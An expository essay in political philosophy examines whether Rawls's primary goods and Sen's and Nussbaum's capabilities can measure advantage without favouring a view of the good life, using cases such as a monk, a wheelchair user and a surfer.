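# Primary goods and capabilities: can a measure of human advantage be neutral about the good life?

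## What a measure of advantage is and what neutrality would require of it

In political philosophy, a measure of advantage is a standard for judging who is better or worse off. Income and happiness are two possible measures. A theory of justice needs a measure because a demand such as "put the worst off first" has no definite meaning until we specify what being badly off is. John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which are things such as liberties, opportunities and income that are useful in almost any life. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen instead proposed capabilities, people's real freedom to do and be various things. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later drew up a list of central capabilities for governments to guarantee. All three claimed, in some sense, not to favour one view of the good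 life over another.

Whoever runs an institution that claims to benefit everyone must be able to explain to people who disagree about how to live what counts as a benefit. The same would be true of whoever runs an artificial intelligence (AI) with that purpose.

Suppose three people each have 20,000 a year. One uses a wheelchair and must spend 6,000 to get about as the others do. Another is a monk who has taken a vow of poverty, and the third is a salaried worker who wants a house and a family. Who is worse off? By income alone, nobody is. After the cost of getting about, the wheelchair user is worse off, with 14,000 left to the others' 20,000. By satisfaction, it may be the worker, who cannot afford the house, if we suppose that the other two are content. It is also doubtful that the monk's 20,000 is any advantage to him.

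### The measure and the rule

A measure only compares people, so a theory also needs a distributive rule to settle who should get what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls these the "metric" and the "rule". Possible rules include equality and priority to the worst off, which means raising the lowest position as far as possible. Nussbaum uses a threshold, a level of each central capability that everyone should reach, and utilitarians seek the largest total. A theory can also apply different rules to different parts of its measure. Arneson explains in *Rawls Responsibility and Distributive Justice* that Rawls requires equal basic liberties for all citizens and applies priority to the worst off only to the other primary goods, with income and wealth as a rough stand-in for them.

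Two rules that use the same measure of advantage can lead to opposite distributions. In *Equality of What?*, the lecture that introduced the idea of capabilities, Amartya Sen (1979) imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone with an exceptional gift for enjoyment. Utility here means pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. Suppose the two have 40,000 to divide, and suppose (the figures are not Sen's) that an income of *x* gives the disabled person a utility of √*x* and the other person 2√*x*. If the rule is to maximise total utility, the disabled person gets 8,000 and the other gets 32,000, because at that point one more unit of money would add the same utility to either of them. If the rule is to equalise utility, the disabled person gets 32,000 and the other gets 8,000.

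So an objection to a rule may not apply to the measure. Sen complains that strict priority to the worst off ranks scores of 3 and 2 above scores of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1, regardless of how much the better-off person loses. That complaint would apply equally whether the scores stood for income or for capabilities. Sen also separates the measure from the rule, saying that one could equalise capabilities, give priority to those who have least, or add them up as utilitarians add up utility.

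### Why Rawls and Sen reject utility

Utility seems to be a neutral measure. It counts the satisfaction a monk finds in prayer and the satisfaction a worker would find in a house, and it ranks neither above the other. Rawls objected to this neutrality. When utilitarians add up satisfactions, he wrote in a passage that Sen quotes, "we ask no questions about their source or quality". If some people enjoy discriminating against others, their enjoyment must be included in the total, weighted by its intensity. Rawls holds that such a pleasure is wrong in itself, because it depends on violating a principle that the person would have accepted in the original position. This is his thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are or what they value.

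Sen thinks the argument needs much less than this. His target is welfarism, the view that one can judge how good a state of affairs is from its utilities alone. Someone who disregards the bigot's pleasure, or gives it less weight than the pleasure of a meal, has already abandoned welfarism, and can do so without appealing to the original position.

Utility may also be less neutral than it looks. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls traced the utilitarian approach in economics to an assumption that all rational members of society pursue a single common good. The monk would probably not accept that description of himself. He prays because he thinks God deserves it, and an official who measures his life in units of satisfaction has taken a view about the purpose of his prayer.

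Sen's two best-known cases pull in opposite directions. A rule that brings everyone up to the same utility gives more money to people with expensive tastes, because they must be, in Sen's words, "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to reach a level that others reach with a sandwich and beer. Rawls avoids this result by measuring goods, on the ground that people are responsible for their own ends. Whether this reasoning applies to the worker in the example depends on whether a house is an expensive taste, which cannot be determined from utility figures alone.

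Suppose now that the disabled person is as satisfied with life as anyone. Sen suggests that he might have a jolly disposition, expect little, believe that heaven will reward him, or see his condition as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. A rule of equal utility gives him nothing extra, since his utility is no lower than anyone else's. A utilitarian will not help him either if the help costs a good deal and adds little to total utility. Sen thinks he still has a claim to help with getting about. If so, the claim cannot rest on utility. Sen begins his criticism of Rawls by adding that it cannot rest on a shortage of primary goods either, because the man has the same goods as other people.

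Low expectations often reflect poor or unjust circumstances, not just temperament. Preferences that have shrunk to fit such circumstances are called adaptive, as when a person who has always been ill believes, and says, that her health is fine. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen lists the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the subjugated housewife, who all come to terms with their lives because they have to endure them. Anyone who judges these lives by utility will find little wrong with them. A sunny temperament is different, since it may owe nothing to injustice. Including it strengthens Sen's case, because even undistorted contentment does not seem to cancel a person's claim to a wheelchair. People disagree about whose preferences are adaptive and who is entitled to say so.

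These cases are reasons not to use utility as the whole measure. Happiness may still matter, and Sen criticizes Rawls's measure for leaving it out altogether. A utilitarian could reply that we should count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and decently treated. But whoever works out which desires those are will rely on some view of what people ought to want, and utility had seemed attractive because it required no such view.

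### Neutral about what, and in which sense

A person's conception of the good is their view of what makes a life worth living; the monk's is a life of prayer without possessions. It often belongs to what Rawls calls a comprehensive doctrine, a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers much or all of life, such as Catholicism. Such doctrines can be "religious or nonreligious" (Rawls, 2005, *Political Liberalism*). *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) quotes Rawls's example of utilitarianism, whose followers apply their principle to everything from personal relations to the law of nations. Rawls thinks that no comprehensive doctrine can serve as a public basis for justice in a society whose members hold many different ones. A measure of advantage that depended on one of these doctrines would be unsuitable for the same reason.

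Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote some ways of life because they are better. A culture minister who subsidises opera because she thinks opera lovers lead finer lives than people who watch game shows is acting as a perfectionist. She need not believe in a single best life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), many perfectionists accept that there are several goods, such as friendship and understanding, that nobody can rank against each other. A measure can therefore leave people a great deal of choice and still be perfectionist.

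The usual argument for neutral institutions starts from respect for persons. Reasonable people disagree about the good life. Nussbaum holds that their doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that a government fails to treat them as equals when it denigrates those doctrines. Perfectionists reply that people can revise their opinions, and that a state respects them as reasoning beings when it offers them good reasons for what it does. The two sides disagree about whether respecting people includes respecting the convictions they have reached, or only their capacity to reach and change them.

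Advocates of neutrality mean different things by it. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes three existing versions, which a tax on alcohol can illustrate.

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave every conception of the good as easy to follow as before. The alcohol tax fails this test because it makes the wine lover's way of life more expensive but not the teetotaller's. Almost every other policy fails too. Patten observes that legally protecting the basic liberties makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to flourish, and that a fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not usually think they owe anyone compensation for this, so he infers that they never accepted a general duty of neutrality of effect.

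Neutrality of aim requires that policymakers not design a policy to favour or hinder any conception of the good. A tax meant to raise revenue meets this requirement, but a tax meant to make drinkers give up their way of life does not.

Neutrality of justification requires that the reasons given for a policy not assume that one conception of the good is better than another. Officials meet this requirement if they defend an alcohol tax by pointing to the cost of treating liver disease, but not if they argue that a sober life is better.

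Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but not always. Constitution-makers might protect all speech alike because they agree with John Stuart Mill that open debate brings out the truth and adds to happiness. They are not trying to help any particular way of life, yet Patten would not call their reasons neutral in any deep sense. It is more contentious whether a policy can be neutral in justification but not in aim. Suppose that legislators establish the majority's church because they expect citizens to obey a state more readily when it is backed by a church. Patten thinks this policy meets both requirements, since the legislators want obedience and have no opinion about the creed, and he concludes that the two requirements are too lax. One can also say that the legislators do aim to promote the church, as a means to obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy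 includes a formulation of neutrality that forbids this, and on that stricter reading, establishing the church is neutral in justification but not in aim.

Patten's own solution is neutrality of treatment, which a state satisfies when its policies equally accommodate rival conceptions of the good. A state that taxes the goods one way of life needs at 15% and the goods a rival way of life needs at 25% violates neutrality of treatment, even if it didn't intend to favor either and nobody changed their habits.

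All these definitions concern what states do. A measure of advantage changes nobody's life until someone attaches a rule to it, but the definitions still apply well enough. Listing an item as an advantage because lives that contain it are better violates neutrality of justification, and listing it in order to promote one way of life violates neutrality of aim. Neutrality of effect is probably too much to ask, because any measure that guides the distribution of money will make some ways of life easier and others harder. Nearly every institution does the same, so a critic who shows only this about primary goods or capabilities has not found a problem particular to them.

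Few defenders of neutrality would extend it to every conception of the good. Lehning, following Rawls, confines it to permissible conceptions, those that respect the principles of justice. Patten excludes conceptions hostile to other people's freedom to live by their own. A measure of advantage can therefore be neutral even if it ignores the enjoyment someone gets from seeing others in a lesser position.

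The monk, the worker and the wheelchair user are harder cases because all three want things that a just society would let them have. Anyone who counts 20,000 as an equal advantage to each of them has to explain how it is an advantage to the monk, who has vowed to own nothing. Anyone who would give the wheelchair user another 6,000 has to explain why public money should pay for getting about but not for the worker's house, without assuming that one of these lives is better than another.

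## Primary goods as what any plan of life needs

Anyone who claims that 20,000 a year is an advantage to a monk who has vowed to own nothing owes him an explanation. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, begins with the idea that each person has to work out by reflection which ends it is rational for him to pursue, and that those ends make up his good. Rawls then argues that people with quite different ends still need many of the same things to pursue them. These are the primary goods, and money is one of them. To keep the argument neutral, he has to derive this common list without ranking people's ends.

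### Goodness as rationality

Rawls defines goodness in three stages. First, a good watch has the properties it is rational to want in a watch, given what people use watches for. It keeps accurate time, for example, and is not too heavy. Second, a watch is good for a particular person if it has the properties it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances, abilities and aims, so a diver and a dinner guest may need different watches. The third stage adds that her aims must themselves be rational. None of this involves a moral judgement, and Rawls points out that we can call a man a good assassin without approving of what assassins do.

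Whether someone's aims are rational depends on the plan of life they belong to. A rational plan is the one the person would choose, from all the plans consistent with the principles of rational choice, if he knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Under these principles, we should take the most effective means to our ends. If we can do everything in Paris that we wanted to do in Rome, and something else as well, we should go to Paris. If two plans have roughly the same aims, we should prefer the one more likely to achieve them. These principles rule out foolish plans, but they give no reason to prefer a life of prayer to a life in sales. The person's own considered choice settles that, and his good consists in carrying out the plan he would choose.

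Plans of life are vague about the distant future, so Rawls includes a principle of postponement. Someone who does not yet know which of several things they will want to do should try to keep them all open. A nineteen-year-old who can't decide between nursing and starting a business has a reason to save money now, because money will help with either.

### Choosing without knowing one's aims

People in the original position are far more uncertain than the nineteen-year-old. Rawls keeps them ignorant of their circumstances to stop anyone from designing principles to suit themselves. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a woman who knew she was a Catholic might propose a Catholic state. Rawls also supposes that they take no interest in one another's interests and are rational in the economist's narrow sense of choosing effective means to given ends.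 He adds that "systems of ends are not ranked in value".

But people who know nothing about their aims seem to have no reason to choose one principle over another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* compares Rawls's solution with that of the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in 1953 that people choosing in similar ignorance would try to maximize average well-being. Harsanyi did not give them a definite motive, so it is hard to see what they would be trying to maximize. Rawls could have given them a motive by supplying a complete account of the human good, but any such account would be controversial.

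Rawls lets the parties in the original position assume only that they have some rational plan of life and that certain general facts about human beings are true. They infer that they will probably do better with more liberty, opportunity, income and wealth than with less. These are things that "a rational man wants whatever else he wants". Health, intelligence and imagination are also useful in any plan, but Rawls classes them as natural primary goods because institutions affect them only indirectly. He compares people by the social primary goods, which institutions distribute.

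Rawls also lists self-respect, which he thinks may be the most important primary good. It consists of a person's conviction that his plan is worth carrying out and his confidence that he can carry it out. People without it may find nothing worth doing, or may lack the will to pursue what they value.

Someone could object that primary goods are only means, and that we should compare people by the satisfaction they get from using them. Rawls replies that justice does not "look behind" the use people make of their rights and opportunities. As long as people's plans respect the principles of justice, nobody has to compare the worth of those plans, so an official can find out what a monk and a worker have without judging the value of prayer or houses.

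### The thin theory and the full theory

Rawls calls the account of goodness he has used so far the thin theory, and contrasts it with what he calls the full theory, not a "thick" one. Paul Weithman, in *Thin and full theories of good* (2015), stresses that these are two accounts of goodness, and that people sometimes confuse the contrast with a very different one. Nussbaum later called her own account "thick", meaning that it covered many parts of life.

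Rawls's thin and full theories of the good differ in the premises they can draw on. The thin theory can draw on the definition of goodness as rationality and on general facts about human wants, abilities and dependence on one another. It can't draw on any principle of justice, because Rawls needs the list of primary goods to derive those principles. If he had put liberty on the list because justice requires equal liberty, and then argued that people who want liberty would choose equal liberty, his argument would have been circular. The full theory comes after the derivation, so it can use the principles. Rawls needs it to say what makes a person morally good or an act generous, and to exclude the pleasure of degrading others from the human goods.

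A theory that is thin in this sense might not be neutral. Suppose someone claimed that every rational plan needs time for prayer, and supported this with alleged facts about human psychology. The claim could belong to a thin theory, because she would have used no principle of justice. But few atheists would call it neutral. The neutrality of the primary goods depends on whether every plan needs them.

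### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls's definition of a person's good assumes little about which ends are worthwhile, as one of his examples shows. He imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would be surprised to meet him and would look for other explanations, such as a neurosis that makes him avoid people. But if it is his nature to enjoy only this, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass. That makes counting grass his good, just as raising children or studying physics might be another person's.

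A perfectionist could agree that this is the best life available to the man and still think it a poor one. Rawls's definition leaves out that second judgement. The argument for primary goods also applies to him quite well, since he needs his fee to live on and the freedom to spend his afternoons in the park.

Rawls's Aristotelian Principle may reintroduce the ranking that he keeps out of the definition. Other things being equal, he says, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some new ones. People tend to move up whichever chains they have started on. The principle does not rank chess above gardening, because neither uses all the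 skills of the other.

Rawls presents the Aristotelian Principle as a fact about human motivation, not as a standard of value. He uses the example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass to show that his definition of a person's good would still hold if the principle were false. He also remarks that religious devotions tend to develop their subtleties almost without end, so a monk's life probably fits the principle. It is less clear whether the life of a hermit who deliberately repeats one short prayer all day does.

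The principle matters more in Rawls's account of self-respect. He thinks people are surer of their own worth when their plans call on their abilities in an interesting way and when people they esteem appreciate what they do. Others tend to appreciate activities that show intricate skill, so an institution that tried to support self-respect on this basis would have a reason to encourage complex ways of life over simple ones. Rawls answers that the principle always applies relative to a person's own talents and situation, and that it is normally enough to belong to some group that values what one does, whether a chess club or a gardening club.

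This answer removes most of the ranking. Nobody has to hold that the chess player's life is better than the hermit's, so Rawls can still claim neutrality of justification. But his case for self-respect now rests partly on an empirical claim that may not hold for everyone. The grass counter may find nobody to admire his counting, and so could get less from this primary good than other people do.

### Do the goods suit some plans better than others?

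Critics soon questioned whether primary goods are as widely useful as Rawls supposed. Michael Teitelman argued in *The Limits of Individualism* (1972) that Rawls had built an individualistic view of human nature into his description of the people in the original position, so it was no surprise that they chose the values of a liberal capitalist democracy. Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good, since they are more useful to people who want to be left to pursue their own projects than to people who think that living well is possible only in a certain kind of society. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), considered someone who leaves the veil of ignorance and discovers that she is a socialist. Her society is built on a preference for more wealth over less, and she cannot accept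 it.

Rodewald (1985), in *Does Liberalism Rest on a Mistake?*, finds two claims in this line of criticism: that some conceptions of the good do not need all the primary goods, and that the goods are more useful for some conceptions than for others.

Rawls had already granted in *A Theory of Justice* that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want a larger share of primary goods. He argued that it was still rational to ask for more behind the veil of ignorance, because nobody has to accept more than they want and nobody suffers from having greater liberty. Suppose someone in the original position does not know whether she will be the worker or the monk. By asking for more income, she gains if she turns out to be the worker and loses nothing if she turns out to be the monk, because she can give the money away.

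This argument works when people can refuse a good without losing anything, but sometimes they can't. Schwartz's socialist can give away her own money, but she will still live among people who work long hours to get more of it. A village that farms its land in common could face a similar problem if a new law let each household sell its share. Every household would have more primary goods, in the form of a valuable asset and a new freedom. But after a few sales the common farm might no longer be workable, which would make the village's shared way of life harder to keep up, even for the families who never wanted to sell.

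Rawls answered his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). Rodewald reports two parts of the reply. Rawls said that he had meant the preference for more primary goods to describe only the people in the original position, who "are to deliberate as if they prefer more rather than less primary goods", and not all actual people. He also said that his critics had produced no evidence that a society just by his principles would in practice favour some conceptions of the good and arbitrarily exclude others.

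The demand for evidence is reasonable. The trouble in the village shows only that the new law lacks neutrality of effect. Communal and ascetic groups also need more of the primary goods than the objection suggests. A monastery needs a roof and some land, and its members need the freedom to associate and worship as they choose. Villagers who want to farm in common could sign an agreement not to sell, and the law could enforce it. Rodewald thinks Rawls's theory fails for another reason, but agrees that the critics had not shown Rawls's assumption about motives to be unfair.

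The words "as if" are harder to defend. In 1971 Rawls put income on the list on the grounds that any plan of life needs it. If that is not true of everyone, he needs another reason for telling people in the original position to deliberate as if it were. He could have told them to deliberate as if they preferred close communities to higher incomes, and they would probably have chosen different principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that the counterexamples showed Rawls needed a new rationale, which he later based on what people need as free and equal citizens.

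### Weighting the goods

Even if every plan of life needed all the primary goods, different plans would need them in different proportions. To say who is worse off overall, someone has to combine the goods into an index, a single score in which each good has a weight.

Suppose a courier earns 30,000 a year and has almost no say in how her firm operates, while a weaver earns 20,000 in a cooperative where the members make decisions together. Suppose also that, on a scale of authority at work from 0 to 10, the courier scores 2 and the weaver 6. If one point of authority is worth *v* in income, the courier's index is 30,000 + 2*v* and the weaver's is 20,000 + 6*v*. The two indexes are equal when *v* is 2,500.

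Someone who works mainly to buy a house might set *v* at 1,000. The courier then scores 32,000 and the weaver 26,000, so the weaver is worse off. Someone who cares more about running things with other people might set *v* at 4,000. The courier then scores 38,000 and the weaver 44,000, so the courier is worse off. A government that gives priority to the worst off would help a different person in each case, although neither person's circumstances have changed.

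Rawls saw the problem of weighting primary goods against each other and tried to limit it. Since his principles deal with basic liberties and fair opportunity separately, only authority, income and wealth need weights. Giving priority to the worst off also requires less precision than adding up utility, because one needs to know only which position is lowest, not by how much. People with more authority usually have more money too, and a director who has more of both than a cleaner is better off at any positive weights.

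These simplifications help with directors and cleaners but not with the courier and the weaver, and people near the bottom may well differ as those two do. Rawls says we need weights only for the least advantaged group, but in a case like this we cannot tell who belongs to that group until we have the weights.

Rawls proposes to find the weights by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of the group to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuition, but hopes to replace a moral judgement with a judgement of prudence. But what is prudent depends on one's plan of life, and Rodewald develops this point into his main objection to Rawls. He contrasts individualists with "relations-centered" people, for whom it would not be rational to give up an equal share of economic and political power for more consumer goods. Suppose that a capitalist economy would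 give the least advantaged group the courier's package, and that an economy of self-managed firms would give them the weaver's. Individualists in that group have reason to prefer the courier's package, and relations-centered people have reason to prefer the weaver's. Rodewald concludes that Rawls's principles cannot decide between the two sides, though they are not biased towards either.

Rodewald objects that if a majority vote within the group decided the answer, justice would depend on which plans of life happened to be common, a fact Rawls himself regards as morally arbitrary. Rawls also accepts that an economic system shapes what people want, so each system might produce a majority that favours it.

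Another way to avoid the problem is to remove authority from the index. Rodewald notes that in 1975 Rawls refused to count political and economic power as a primary good. Leaving it out makes comparisons much easier, but it amounts to setting *v* at zero, which suits the person who wants a house better than it suits the weaver. There might be good reasons for that choice, such as the need for an index that everyone can check, but they would have to be practical, because the claim that every plan needs income does not determine how much income a vote at work is worth.

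### The verdict on the monk

The monk and the worker can each expect 20,000 a year, so by this measure they are equally well off if their liberties, opportunities and other primary goods are also the same. Neither the monk's contentment nor the vow that prevents him from using the money affects his score. If he gives the money away, he presumably does not become one of the worst off, with a claim to more, because the measure is based on what someone in his position can expect to receive, and he could have kept it.

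This treats him fairly in one respect, since nobody has to judge whether his vow is wise. But Rawls first counted the money as an advantage because a rational person wants it whatever else he wants, and that is not true of this monk. *A Theory of Justice* offers, as its best replacement, the reason that he would have wanted the money if he had not known he was going to be a monk. He might answer that he sees no reason to measure his life by what he would have wanted if he had forgotten his vocation. The possibility that he may lose his vocation and need the money to start again is a sensible reason for him to keep a claim to an income. But that reason appeals to his freedom to change his plan, and he still does not need the money for the plan he has now.

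## Primary goods as what free and equal citizens need

From 1980 on, Rawls based his case for primary goods partly on people's freedom to change their minds about how to live. A monk who never spends his income, for example, may one day lose his vocation and need the money. *Justice as Fairness* (2001) describes primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, and no longer as what it is rational to want whatever else one wants. Rawls admits there that *A Theory of Justice* was at best ambiguous on this point, and he credits Teitelman with noticing the difficulty first.

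The new argument openly relies on a moral ideal. *Liberal Purposes* (1991) dates the change to Rawls's Dewey Lectures of 1980 and reports that he has since insisted that his theory centers on a moral conception of the person and does not aim to be morally neutral. Any neutrality he still claims must therefore be narrower.

### The two moral powers

Rawls thinks of citizens as having two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them because they are fair, not just because someone enforces them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to have, revise and rationally pursue one. Citizens are equals because they all have these powers to the minimum degree that full cooperation requires, so someone with a finer sense of justice than her neighbours has no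 larger claim than they do.

Citizens are free partly because their legal standing does not depend on their current conception of the good. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest commitments changed, but in a society of free citizens a convert like him keeps the same basic rights and property. Citizens are also free in that they can make claims on institutions in their own right. Rawls contrasts them with slaves, who did not count as a source of claims. Laws against maltreating slaves therefore rested on the interests of slaveholders or of society in general.

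Rawls accepts that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their religious convictions, so the monk need not think of his vows as provisional. The state keeps an income available to him because he is a citizen who could leave the monastery, whatever he thinks about leaving. This is a better reason than the one Rawls gave in 1971, which rested on what the monk would hypothetically want. But it assumes that a person's standing as a citizen is separate from his faith, and some believers would dispute that.

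### The five kinds of primary goods

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls connected the goods to this conception of the person and sorted them into five kinds:

1. The basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association and the political liberties. People need these to develop both moral powers and to exercise them.
2. Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from. These allow people to pursue different ends and to act on a decision to change them.
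3. The powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, which give people room to govern themselves and to work with others.
4. Income and wealth, which are useful for almost any end because people can exchange them for other things.
5. The social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

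The last of these, the social bases of self-respect, is narrower than the self-respect Rawls listed in 1971. He now counts only the institutions that support the attitude, such as equal basic rights and the public recognition that everyone has them, and not the attitude itself. The man who counts blades of grass may never find anyone who admires his counting, but he now scores no lower on this good because he has the same public standing as everyone else.

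The third kind of good includes authority at work, which Rawls had left out in 1975. But in the simplest version of his rule, he still identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth alone, once everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities. The weaver's vote in her cooperative then doesn't count when we compare her with the courier. Rawls asks whether worker-managed firms should receive subsidies, at least for a time, if they encourage the virtues a democracy needs, and says he has no idea. The weaver might get public help on that ground, but her wish to run things with other people would not be the reason.

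Rawls works out what citizens need from the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, and then hopes that people with different doctrines will accept the resulting list. He considers and rejects another way to make the list neutral, which is to look at the doctrines people actually hold and take a kind of average of what their followers need. He wants the goods to be fair to citizens, not to strike a balance between doctrines. Averaging also has a practical drawback, since a worker's claim would shrink if many other people became monks and lowered the average need for income.

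### Responsibility for ends

The 1982 essay also divides responsibility between society and its members. Citizens together maintain equal liberties and fair opportunities and ensure that everyone has a fair share of the other primary goods. Each person is responsible for fitting their ends to the share they can expect. Rawls thinks it would be unfair to give less to people who have kept their wants modest in order to spare others the consequences of not moderating theirs. His argument assumes that people can revise their ends over time, which is part of the second moral power, but not that they choose their tastes.

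The worker who wants a house has his 20,000, and if houses near his job cost too much, he must save, move or settle for something smaller. Nobody has to decide whether a house is an expensive taste. He would have a complaint of justice only if his share were unfair, for example because a few families had inherited all the land. The wheelchair user's 6,000 is different because she cannot revise her need to get about, and Sen pressed Rawls hard on cases like hers.

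Religious duties are a harder case for this account. A woman who believes that God commands her to make a costly pilgrimage does not see it as a preference she could adjust to suit her budget. She is still in the same position as the worker and has to save for it. Rawls can say that he treats them both equally, as citizens. She can reply that he has put a command in the same category as a wish, which only someone outside her religion would do.

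### Neutral in aim but not in effect

Rawls (1988) argues in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* that a liberal theory can use ideas of the good that are not merely instrumental, and that it need not be arbitrarily biased towards individualism. His own theory uses several such ideas, including the primary goods and the political virtues, which are the qualities of character that help to keep institutions just. He allows ideas of the good only if citizens who regard one another as free and equal can share them, and only if the ideas do not presuppose any comprehensive doctrine.

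Within these limits, Rawls claims neutrality of aim, both in 1988 and in *Political Liberalism*, and adds that citizens should have an equal opportunity to pursue any permissible conception of the good. His theory also has a form of neutrality of justification, because it bans premises from comprehensive doctrines. But Rawls does not claim to have justified his principles without any moral values, because the ideal of the citizen is a moral value. *Confronting race through Rawls's political philosophy* (2025) points out that he also would not condone a conception of the good based on the superiority of one race over another.

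Rawls gives up neutrality of effect because he thinks no society could achieve it. For example, a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out under equal liberty. He agrees with the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin that there is "no social world without loss", and he accepts that some of the ways of life that disappear may be worth regretting.

Rawls says a liberal society would be unfairly biased if unjust conditions allowed only individualistic ways of life to endure in it, or made them so predominant that religious and communal associations could not flourish. The villagers who lost their common farm must therefore show that the rules under which they lost it were unjust, since the loss alone does not establish bias. Rawls admits that the only standard for judging the rules is a reasonable political conception of justice. This position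 is defensible, but it means no count of vanished communities could by itself refute the claim to neutrality. The argument has to turn to the ideal of the citizen from which the rules come.

### The surfer

An index of liberties, opportunities and income leaves out free time. The economist R. A. Musgrave complained in 1974 that it treats a skilled worker who earns a wage in twenty hours a week as no better off than an unskilled worker who needs sixty hours to earn the same. It also seems to favour people who choose not to work. Someone who surfs all day has no income, so he appears to be among the worst off and to have a claim to support from people with jobs.

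Rawls replied in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* that those who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) describes two ways to reach this result. We can assume that everyone works a standard day, or we can add leisure to the index of primary goods. Under the second option, if the standard working day is eight hours, a full-time worker has sixteen hours of leisure and the surfer has twenty-four. Rawls counts the surfer's eight extra hours as equal to the index of the least advantaged people who work a standard day.

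Suppose those people earn 20,000. If leisure is left out, the surfer scores 0 and the worker 20,000. Including leisure raises the surfer's score to 20,000 as well, so the surfer cannot claim to be worse off. If we also assume that each hour counts equally, someone who works four hours a day for 10,000 gets another 10,000 for her free time and also scores 20,000.

In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made a liberal case for an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. According to the Basic Income Earth Network, he argues that it is unfair to treat leisure as a primary good, because a theory that is neutral about the good life should not favour people who prefer income to free time. The freedom that matters to him is the freedom "to choose among the various lives one might wish to lead" (quoted in *Justifying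 Basic Income*, 1996).

Van Parijs's positive argument concerns resources that nobody made. He imagines two people, Crazy, who loves money, and Lazy, who loves leisure. If they have equal claims to a valley that would rent for 10,000 a year, and Crazy farms all of it, he uses Lazy's half as well as his own and should pay Lazy 5,000 a year. *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu*, which criticizes Van Parijs, classes this as an argument from compensation, not an argument that the surfer deserves a reward for some contribution or that we should merely tolerate his being paid.

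The argument from resources is harder for Rawls to answer than the complaint about leisure. If leisure is counted, the surfer is no worse off than the worker, but he may still be entitled to a share in a valley nobody made. A follower of Rawls could reply that the valley yields rent only because other people build roads and buy crops, so a share in it should go to those who take part. It is also unclear what Lazy loses when Crazy farms land Lazy would have left alone.

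Van Parijs's own position may not be fully neutral either. In *Should surfers be ostracized?*, Birnbaum (2011) examines his wish to combine a basic income with a strong public work ethos, which would lead people to work more at a given tax rate. A state that encourages disapproval of people who choose not to work is hardly neutral in aim, even if it also pays them an income.

Whether Rawls's index is neutral depends on the rate at which it converts leisure into income. If eight hours of leisure counted as 12,000 of income instead of 20,000, the surfer would be worse off than the worker and would have a claim to support. Rawls chooses the rate to express the idea that all citizens should do their part in society's work if work is available, and does not derive it from how much anyone values free time. A monk who prays all day is then in the surfer's position unless prayer counts as work. Someone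 must also decide whether a parent at home with small children is at leisure.

### A community that limits its children's schooling

Some religious communities want to live apart from the modern world and keep their children's schooling short. Rawls asks less of them than Kant or Mill might, since Kant's and Mill's liberalisms could require schools to foster autonomy and individuality as ideals for all of life. He requires that children learn their constitutional and civic rights, including the fact that leaving their religion is not a crime. Schools should also prepare them to support themselves and encourage the political virtues. He wants those who stay as adults not to do so out of ignorance or fear of punishment for offences that exist only within the sect.

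Parents may object that a child who learns all this will often adopt a liberal view of life in general. Rawls grants that this may happen and says that we may have to accept it, "often with regret". He answers with the distinction between aim and effect. The school's aim is to teach citizenship, and the wider conclusions some pupils draw are an effect of that teaching.

The second moral power makes the distinction hard to maintain. If children have an interest in being able to revise their conception of the good, a lesson on the right to leave may not be enough. A girl who knows she may leave, but has never encountered another way of life or learned a trade she could practise outside her community, can do little with that right. Yet the more a school does to make leaving a real option, the closer it comes to the education in autonomy that Rawls wanted to avoid.

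### Whose ideal of the citizen?

Surfers and separatist parents can object that Rawls measures their lives by an ideal they do not share. *Considerations of Social Justice* adds that he assumes too much about people's capacities, and reports Nussbaum's complaint that his "normal" citizen needs a high degree of rationality. But people could still contest the ideal even if everyone had these capacities. For example, a believer can be able to revise her faith and still deny that this ability should determine her public standing.

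Rawls answers that the ideal of the free and equal citizen is political. In his 1985 essay *Justice As Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, he proposed to apply the principle of toleration to philosophy, so that a public conception of justice would depend as little as possible on disputed doctrines. He takes the ideal from the public culture of democratic societies, meaning their constitutions, their declarations of rights and the traditions of interpreting them. It describes how citizens should treat one another in politics and leaves open what a person ultimately is.

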